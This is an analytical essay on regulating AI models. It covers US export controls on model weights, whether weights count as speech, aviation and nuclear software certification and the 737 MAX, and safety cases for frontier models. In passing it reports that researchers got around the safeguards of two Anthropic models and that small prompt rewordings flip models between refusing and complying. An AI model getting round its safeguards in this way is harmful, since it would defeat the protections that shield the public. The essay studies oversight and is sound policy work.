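The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, presented the control together with new restrictions on chips in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The bureau added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

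Under the 2025 rule, exporters would have needed a licence to send model weights to any destination unless an exception applied. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 foreign places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, for which officials would have presumed approval, with denial presumed for all others. The encryption rules had treated publication online as an export, but the 2025 rule did not cover published weights. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them online for anyone to download. Officials could enforce a rule like this against companies that wanted to keep their weights private, but not against developers who wanted to publish them.

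The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the rescission on 19 November 2026 and confirms that nobody ever enforced the rule. The rescission removed 4E091 from the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has no export classification for model weights. Its new controls apply to chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

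Commerce briefly controlled two models by another route. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The government acted after reports that researchers had got around the models' safeguards and could use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos requirement on 26 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

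Unlike with PGP, one letter to one company cut off access worldwide, because customers used the models on servers that Anthropic controlled and had no copies of their own. But it also cut off Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Such a letter could not have cut off access to a model whose weights were already public.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights. The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the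 rules still don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It says that access to the weights themselves would probably be an export. A customer sued in June, but Commerce withdrew the letter a week later.

### Are weights speech?

Even an effective control on weights could violate the First Amendment. *Junger* protects source code, and researchers study and build on published weights as they do source code. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expression. Courts would then apply their strictest test to any law that restricted them, although the essay accepts that some laws could pass.

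Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. This reply is strong because both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Almost nobody can read a billion weights, so they are more like object code, whose status the *Bernstein* panel left undecided. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a chatbot's answers are hard to understand as messages from any human, since its developers may disagree with them, but it accepts that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension.

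Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Yet they would treat limits on open release, or on access to a hosted model, as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are protected and would build free-speech safeguards into any licensing regime either way.

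Even if weights are speech, a control might survive the test that *Junger* describes. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it in a direct and material way. Officials could hardly show this for a ban on exporting weights that thousands of people abroad have already downloaded, but they might for a licence that developers need before they first publish. The licence would also need the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked, including a short deadline for officials to decide. They would find it harder to meet that deadline for a frontier model than for four pages of source code, because they would have to test the model before they could argue against its release.

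## How aviation and nuclear regulators approve software they cannot fully check

Airliners and nuclear reactors have depended on software for decades, and regulators approve them without reading all of the code. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and it approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that software causes harm through its effects on the world around it, so nobody can judge whether a program is safe without knowing where it will run. An autopilot that suits one aircraft could be dangerous in another that responds differently to its controls.

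Hazards also come from interactions between systems that are supposed to be separate. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) mentions an incident in which false signals from a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, made the slats on the front of the wings retract during take-off. Slats give a wing extra lift at low speed. An inspector who studied either system alone would have had little reason to expect this.

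The FAA expects good general practice from programmers, such as following coding rules and keeping careful records of changes. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to expecting good metal in a component, which is necessary but doesn't show whether the component is right for the aircraft.

### Eight steps from an autopilot to an approval

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps. Suppose a company is developing an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude.

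1. Engineers describe the environment: how the aircraft flies, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the trained pilots who will use the autopilot.
2. They write system requirements, which state what the autopilot must achieve but not how. For example, it must keep the aircraft within a set distance of the chosen altitude.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances in which the autopilot, in that environment, could cause harm. It might push the nose down when nobody has told it to.
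4. They write safety requirements to limit each hazard. An unwanted dive might have to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type.
5. They validate these requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard. A remedy can create new hazards (a fire-suppression system can itself fail), so the engineers repeat the analysis until it settles down.
6. They write a specification of how the autopilot will work. If they notice a new hazard while doing so, they report it to the engineers responsible for the whole system.
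7. They build the autopilot and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. They put together an assurance case, a broader version of a safety case, which argues from the evidence that all this work was enough. The regulator can use it to decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

Most of the close reading of code happens in the seventh step. Even there, companies mainly use code reviews, automated analysis and testing, and very little mathematical proof. Most of the other work concerns what the autopilot should do and what could go wrong if it didn't.

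### How the danger determines the work

American rules rank failures in five categories by their effect on the aircraft. A catastrophic failure "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". Below it are hazardous, major and minor failures, and failures with no effect. More severe failures must be rarer. The usual targets are one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, one per ten million for hazardous ones, and one per 100,000 for major ones. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

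Rushby explains the one-in-a-billion figure simply. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours altogether. If each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each must happen less than once in about a billion hours.

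Regulators have kept the same target even though manufacturers now build some aircraft types by the thousand and airlines fly them for more hours a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a system that just met the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

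The ranking also determines how much work developers must do on each piece of software. Most follow DO-178C, guidelines published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart. Each program gets a level from A to E based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to, and its developers must meet the objectives for that level. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level for the previous edition, DO-178B, and Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives them for DO-178C.

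| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 63 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective states what developers must achieve and usually leaves the method to them. For example, the software's requirements must comply with those of the larger system, and the team must have a procedure for reporting problems and controlling changes. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires people outside the development team to check more of the work.

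One Level A objective shows how developers can look for unwanted behaviour without predicting everything a program might do. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own. They must write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

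Holloway, a NASA engineer, made a first attempt to sort the 71 Level A objectives by purpose. He judged that 21 bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 bear on how much confidence the evidence deserves, and 14 provide context. So a large part of what the guidelines require is evidence about how carefully the developers worked.

### Who does the checking

In aviation, the company seeking approval does most of the checking. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the company carries out the planned work and submits a limited set of documents, including a plan. It must let officials see the rest on request. The FAA may choose not to take part in the liaison process at all. For Level D software, the source code isn't part of the data that define the approved design. A company may propose an alternative to DO-178C,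 but if it uses DO-178C, it must meet every objective for the software's level.

Before changing approved software, the company's engineers must also work out what the change could affect and which checks to repeat. If their analysis is right, officials can keep track of the program without starting their review again after each change.

Even checking the company's evidence takes a vast amount of work, so the FAA has long delegated much of it to designated engineering representatives. The FAA approves these representatives, but they work for the companies they oversee. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest. The case for it is that an employee may know a system much better than a visiting official, and that the FAA gets far more oversight than it could staff itself. However, Rushby was already worried in 2011 because manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without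 a tradition of safety work and supervising their subcontractors less closely than before.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this model. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program failing exactly that often would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting through it:

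e^(−T / 10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

That is about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 342 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. If the developers changed the program halfway through, they would also have to show that the change had not introduced a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same obstacle by a different argument. They conclude that someone who has watched a program run perfectly for a while, and has no other information, should give it an even chance of running perfectly for the same time again. After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has a one-in-two chance of lasting another 1,000, about one in eleven of lasting another 10,000, and about one in a million of lasting another billion. A thousand hours of testing therefore provides very little evidence about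 the rare failures that matter most in an aircraft.

Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the program improves, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate fell by about three quarters with each fix. The developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

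Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a well-known experiment, researchers tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Testing can't easily settle whether a particular set of versions is independent. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, which is far too often for an aircraft, engineers could test them for a century and probably never see it happen.

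Computers can now simulate years of operation much faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this makes much longer tests feasible. But the results are reliable only if the simulator behaves like the real world and the software that checks the answers is correct, and both are hard to establish to one part in a billion.

### Approval without proof of the target

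DO-178C doesn't claim to solve this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omitted guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods didn't produce results that deserved confidence. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recalled their earlier paraphrase of DO-178B's position: regulators demand a very low probability of failure, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admitted some people called this a caricature.

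The paraphrase does identify a real gap. The targets for aircraft are about how often something fails, while the objectives for software are about whether it is correct. Doing more to check that a program is correct does not obviously make it fail only once in a billion hours. Rushby tries to connect the two with a simple inequality:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect).

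He calls software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Aviation regulators in effect assume imperfect software will fail, so they set the last term to 1 and rely entirely on careful development to make imperfection unlikely. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, so they set the middle term to 1 and ask for extensive random testing, typically to show the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

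If Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, the aviation assumption implies that developers following DO-178B have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving a dangerous flaw. Rushby doesn't believe this. Judging by reported incidents, he thinks recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. Extensive testing of whole aircraft could account for a factor of 1,000 of that reliability, which would leave about one chance in 10,000 that a Level A program is imperfect. These rough estimates suggest that regulators have been approving software that falls well short of the official target.

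Aviation software still has a remarkable safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had never attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. A software-based warning system has also largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which once caused half of all aviation deaths.

Rushby gives several possible reasons for the safety record besides the guidelines. Investigators study every accident and serious incident, and standards committees learn from the results. Passenger aircraft resemble each other, and big changes come only every 10 or 20 years. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience. He doesn't know how much each factor contributes, partly because companies don't publish their internal data.

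These reasons are less reassuring for a new kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that it will fail next time. This estimate applies only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two software projects are. In their view, regulators who can't confirm an extreme safety target before a system enters service should admit to limited confidence, set a less demanding target, or refuse approval. They regard how much risk to accept as a political decision that can't be settled by technical evidence.

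### The 737 MAX

Holloway and Graydon (2018) observe in *Explicate '78* that DO-178C relies on work others have already done in a separate safety process and in setting the requirements for the larger system. If the engineers who rank the hazards make a mistake, programmers can meet every objective and still produce dangerous software. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can happen.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle more like the older models. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

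On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both crashes a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's angle of attack was too high, and the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020.

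Boeing's hazard analysis classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. Indonesian investigators found that, because of this classification, Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis of the possible causes. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe offered no protection because nobody had classed this failure as catastrophic.

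The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But Boeing had not simulated the failed sensor, which set off several other alarms at the same time. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one go, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

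An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the approval itself and found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the documents submitted to the FAA. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing for withholding important information and the FAA for weak oversight of the Boeing employees who did checks on the agency's behalf. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over such employees. The Indonesian investigators also found faults outside Boeing, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records at Lion Air.

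Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, and through it to earlier mistakes about the environment, hazards or requirements, or to wider organisational failures. They call MCAS a typical but egregious example, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor.

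The investigations of MCAS support this view. When it received a false sensor reading, the software did what its designers intended, so an inspector who compared every line of code with the specification could have approved it. To find the danger, somebody had to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong, how strongly the software would react, and what the pilots would see and hear at the time. They could have answered much of this from a description of the system, without the code.

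The broader claim is harder to test because investigators see mistakes that occur in flight, while companies don't disclose the programming errors they catch earlier. It also depends on what counts as a software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is true only if a program that correctly follows a bad requirement doesn't count as a failure. Distinguishing programming errors from bad requirements helps engineers know what to fix, but regulators are responsible for both.

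Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from the two sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It also responds only once to each event, and no longer moves the tail further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls. The sensor check is an example of a general method that Rushby described in 2011. A small monitor watches for violations of a safety requirement, and other systems ignore the program's output if the monitor raises an alarm. The aircraft then loses a function instead of flying with a faulty one. For MCAS this was safer, because pilots could fly the aircraft without it.

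### How nuclear plants limit what must be trusted

Nuclear engineers use the same idea on a larger scale. They set safe operating limits on quantities such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow. A separate protection system measures these quantities and shuts the reactor down if they approach the limits. It doesn't need detailed information about what is happening inside the core, and it can respond to the effects of a mistake in the ordinary control software without identifying the cause.

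A protection system can also be much simpler than the plant it protects. Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 paper that its software could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. Because the system acts only when something else has gone wrong, engineers can test it one emergency at a time. By the same arithmetic, about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. A laboratory can run that many tests, but the result holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

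Some nuclear targets are much stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, and the limit for a later British reactor, the UK EPR, was one in a billion. Testing to even the Sizewell standard would take about 30 million demands without a failure. Engineers therefore combine different kinds of protective systems. Sizewell B, for example, backs up its computerised protection with a system that does not rely on software.

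Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands may fail together more often than once in a million, since the same difficult emergency may cause both to fail. Rushby thinks engineers can make a stronger argument if one of the two is simple enough that it may be perfect. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple monitor contains any dangerous flaw. Engineers can then multiply these figures, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. They would still need good evidence for the second figure, which is much easier to get for a short program than for a long one.

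Aircraft designers can borrow only part of this approach because an aircraft has to keep flying when its instruments disagree, whereas a reactor can usually shut down. They can use a monitor to disconnect an autopilot or MCAS, but some part of the flight controls must keep working whatever the monitor reports.

Britain's nuclear industry was also an early user of safety cases, and regulators came to expect them from plant operators. The method became much better known after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992.

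DO-178C, by contrast, specifies what evidence companies should produce but mostly leaves out why that evidence would make an aircraft safe. Rushby sees advantages in both standards and safety cases. A standard draws on the experience of many people and sets a solid minimum, but it changes slowly and may require too much for one part of a system and too little for another. A safety case can fit a particular system closely and allow new techniques, but fewer people examine it, and the people who write it may set out to confirm what they already believe. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

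Likewise, a protection system can only be as good as the list of dangers its designers considered. Nuclear engineers choose a set of worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, as designed. The tsunami that followed was more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for. It flooded the site and knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

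## How far the comparison with safety-critical engineering carries over to AI

A company that tried to take a chatbot through the eight steps of aircraft certification could not complete the first, which is to describe the setting in which the system will be used. Autopilot engineers can describe the aircraft, the sensors and the pilots' training. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that people will ask it about contracts, rashes and broken code, and that other firms will connect it to their own tools, but nobody can list all these settings in advance. Engineers need to know the setting before they can start looking for hazards.

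AI developers usually start from the harm instead. They pick a few catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and ask whether their model could contribute to one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that this leaves it unclear what counts as a hazard. One definition of catastrophic harm it discusses requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a model had learned a slightly wrong goal, safety engineers would already call that a hazard. Under the catastrophic-harm definition, it is hard to say whether the goal counts from the start or only once someone can foresee harm on that scale. A short list of catastrophes also leaves out lesser harms, such as those from a model that flatters its users.

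Hazard analysis works for a particular use. If a hospital wants a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, engineers can ask what happens when it ranks a heart attack as minor and the nurse who checks its recommendations is busy. But they would have to repeat the analysis for a bank that used the same model.

Checking the software against its requirements is also difficult. Aviation engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't do this with a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that carry out a given requirement. Looking for code that the tests never run is useless too. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

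Developers write down how they want their models to behave, but a rule like "don't help anyone commit fraud" is much vaguer than "stay within 100 feet of the chosen altitude," which a tester can check by measuring.

Aviation's targets for failure rates also treat failures as accidents, whereas some chatbot users want the safeguards to fail and will keep rewording a request until they do. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time. A flaw that one prompt in a billion triggers by accident may never matter, but once someone finds it and posts it online, anyone can use it.

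Finally, approval to carry passengers comes late in an aircraft's development, which is reasonable because an unfinished aircraft endangers few people apart from its test crew. An unreleased model can do harm if its developers let it run code and use tools, and a thief could copy its weights. A regulator that could only refuse a release could not prevent harm that happened earlier. Nuclear licensing is a better precedent here, since American regulators traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

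### The case for containing today's models

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has often compared AI with safer industries. At a 2024 meeting described in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he pointed out that an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone can sell it, and that a medicine must go through clinical trials. He added that similar standards are hard to apply to AI because deep learning is opaque.

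*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) compares AI with aviation and nuclear power, whose oversight governments have successfully delegated to expert agencies. People could analyse those technologies, specify what they should do, and audit them against regulations. The paper argues that nobody can do this directly with a deep-learning system, because its behaviour emerges unpredictably from training rather than from intentional design.

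They would keep the expert agency but adapt it. They want policymakers to contain the risks from today's opaque models while supporting research into AI designs that engineers can prove safe. They expect effective governance to require a consolidated authority, licences, compulsory disclosures about training data and modelling, formal verification of how systems behave, and the power to intervene quickly.

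The contrast between AI and older technologies is less sharp than it may seem. Nobody could show that aircraft software met its one-in-a-billion target either, and regulators approved it anyway. But aircraft engineers could say what each part of a program was for, which helped them notice when something was missing.

Formal verification is also an odd item on the list, because opaque models are so difficult to verify. Levy and Perl report that exact verification methods become impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The requirement makes more sense for the provably safe designs that are supposed to come later. Until those designs exist, a regulator would have to rely mainly on containment, through licences and emergency powers.

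In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell calls it a trap to think of safety researchers as people who are handed an AI system and then have to make it safe. He compares this to being asked to make an alien spaceship safe after it lands. He wants the whole field to change how it builds systems, so that they are made well enough not to need testing. Aviation hasn't achieved this, since aircraft engineers design carefully and still test a great deal.

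### A neural network with a complete specification

Engineers can already guarantee the behaviour of some small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One of them can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report no conflict. Bad advice could send the aircraft towards the other one.

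Engineers can calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. For a full-scale system, the table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can learn to reproduce the table in much less space, but it makes mistakes. Christensen and colleagues therefore compared the network's answer with the table at every point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if it finds none.

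The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each and reproduced at least 97 percent of the table. With the corrections added, the system for turns was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table and gave the right answer at every point in it.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft also encounter situations between them. In the system for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The full versions of these systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations to cover. Still, the guarantee is much stronger than testing a sample could provide, and it was possible because engineers already had the right answer for every point. A language model has no such table, and there would be little need for the model if someone could write one.

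### What aviation regulators accept from machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have both begun, cautiously, to deal with machine learning in aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as standards-first. EASA sorts uses of AI into those that assist a person, those in which a person and an AI system work as a team, and more advanced automation. Its guidance so far covers only the first two.

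EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must show that their data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and test the model on separate data. They must also put a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs, and be able to trace how they produced each version. The model then stays fixed. If the developers later move it to different hardware, they must work out which evidence they need to produce again.

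Even with this evidence, EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will also accept only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because little could go wrong, since it is at Level D and the pilot can ignore the recommendation. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, the training data and the test results. The FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and did not relax the requirements for the neural network.

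A joint American and European committee has been drafting a standard for machine learning that would work alongside DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition would cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for more critical software. The FAA worried that the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the model meets them.

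European rules are further along than American ones but not finished. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal sets out a general framework, and a second, planned for 2026, would fit it to the different parts of aviation. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and says it should maintain the current level of safety. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain.

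Approval under these arrangements would mean that a fixed model had met its requirements in a defined set of conditions, and that its developers had kept good records of how they made it. Regulators could give that assurance about an altitude adviser but not about a general-purpose model, because nobody has defined the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model.

### Certifying a failure rate

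Levy and Perl propose the more direct method of measuring how often a network fails. A regulator would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and in what range of conditions. For a car's automatic emergency brake, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and electrical noise in the sensor. Levy and Perl regard the acceptable rate as a value judgement that engineers cannot make alone. NDTV quotes Russell similarly urging governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

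The test does not require access to the network's weights. It starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. The tester makes many copies with small random changes and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often such changes would make the network choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this with other randomly chosen pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

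In a check on networks with about 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. But being within 1 percent is not much help if the target is one failure in a billion, because that target depends on very rare scores. The bell curve may be badly wrong about those even if it fits most of the scores well.

The margin for sampling error creates another problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the measured average by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). To be 99 percent confident, testers need to make this 0.01:

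n = ln 100 / (2t²).

Testers need about 23,000 pictures for a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion. At a million pictures a second, the larger test would take roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is very conservative, and other methods need far fewer samples. If testers just counted failures and saw none, about 4.6 billion independent trials would be enough. But the target for the brake is one failure in a billion hours, so they would still have to work out how many pictures correspond to an hour of driving.

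Their emergency brake is a proof of concept, and they leave a full trial on a real system to later work. A certificate of this kind would cover random changes within the agreed range, but not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions. It would need renewing whenever the developers materially changed the system or its conditions of use changed.

The method is also less suited to language models. When testers add random typing errors to a sentence, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. Replacing words with synonyms usually produces scores closer to a bell curve, but it tests a different kind of change. Neither test measures how a model responds to someone trying to mislead it.

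### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can rest on whatever evidence suits the system and does not have to be built around a failure rate. The developer of a frontier model can argue that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research priority in 2024.

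*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template for arguing that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument rests on the claims that the model, even without safeguards, would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers can make this argument only while their models are weak enough. It would have been hard to make for Claude Mythos 5 after the reports that led the government to restrict it.

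Anthropic's 2024 policy and Google DeepMind's safety framework both include safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The companies also define levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. Feakins and colleagues compare these to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for cars and industrial equipment. Industry standards usually define safety integrity levels, whereas AI companies have set their own capability levels under voluntary commitments.

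Feakins and colleagues are not against safety cases for AI, but they think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases are arguments, made once a model is finished, that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

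They illustrate the alternative with a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its developers would first look for the source of the hazard, which is partly the relevant science in the training data. They can't remove all of it, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk or reduce it further. British regulation often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets this person stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

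The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have already partly answered them. Clymer and colleagues, in one of the founding papers, say that they deliberately concentrate on decisions about release and that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues suggest a separate safety case for the first stage of training, and others discuss monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases for each stage can miss how an early choice affects later ones.

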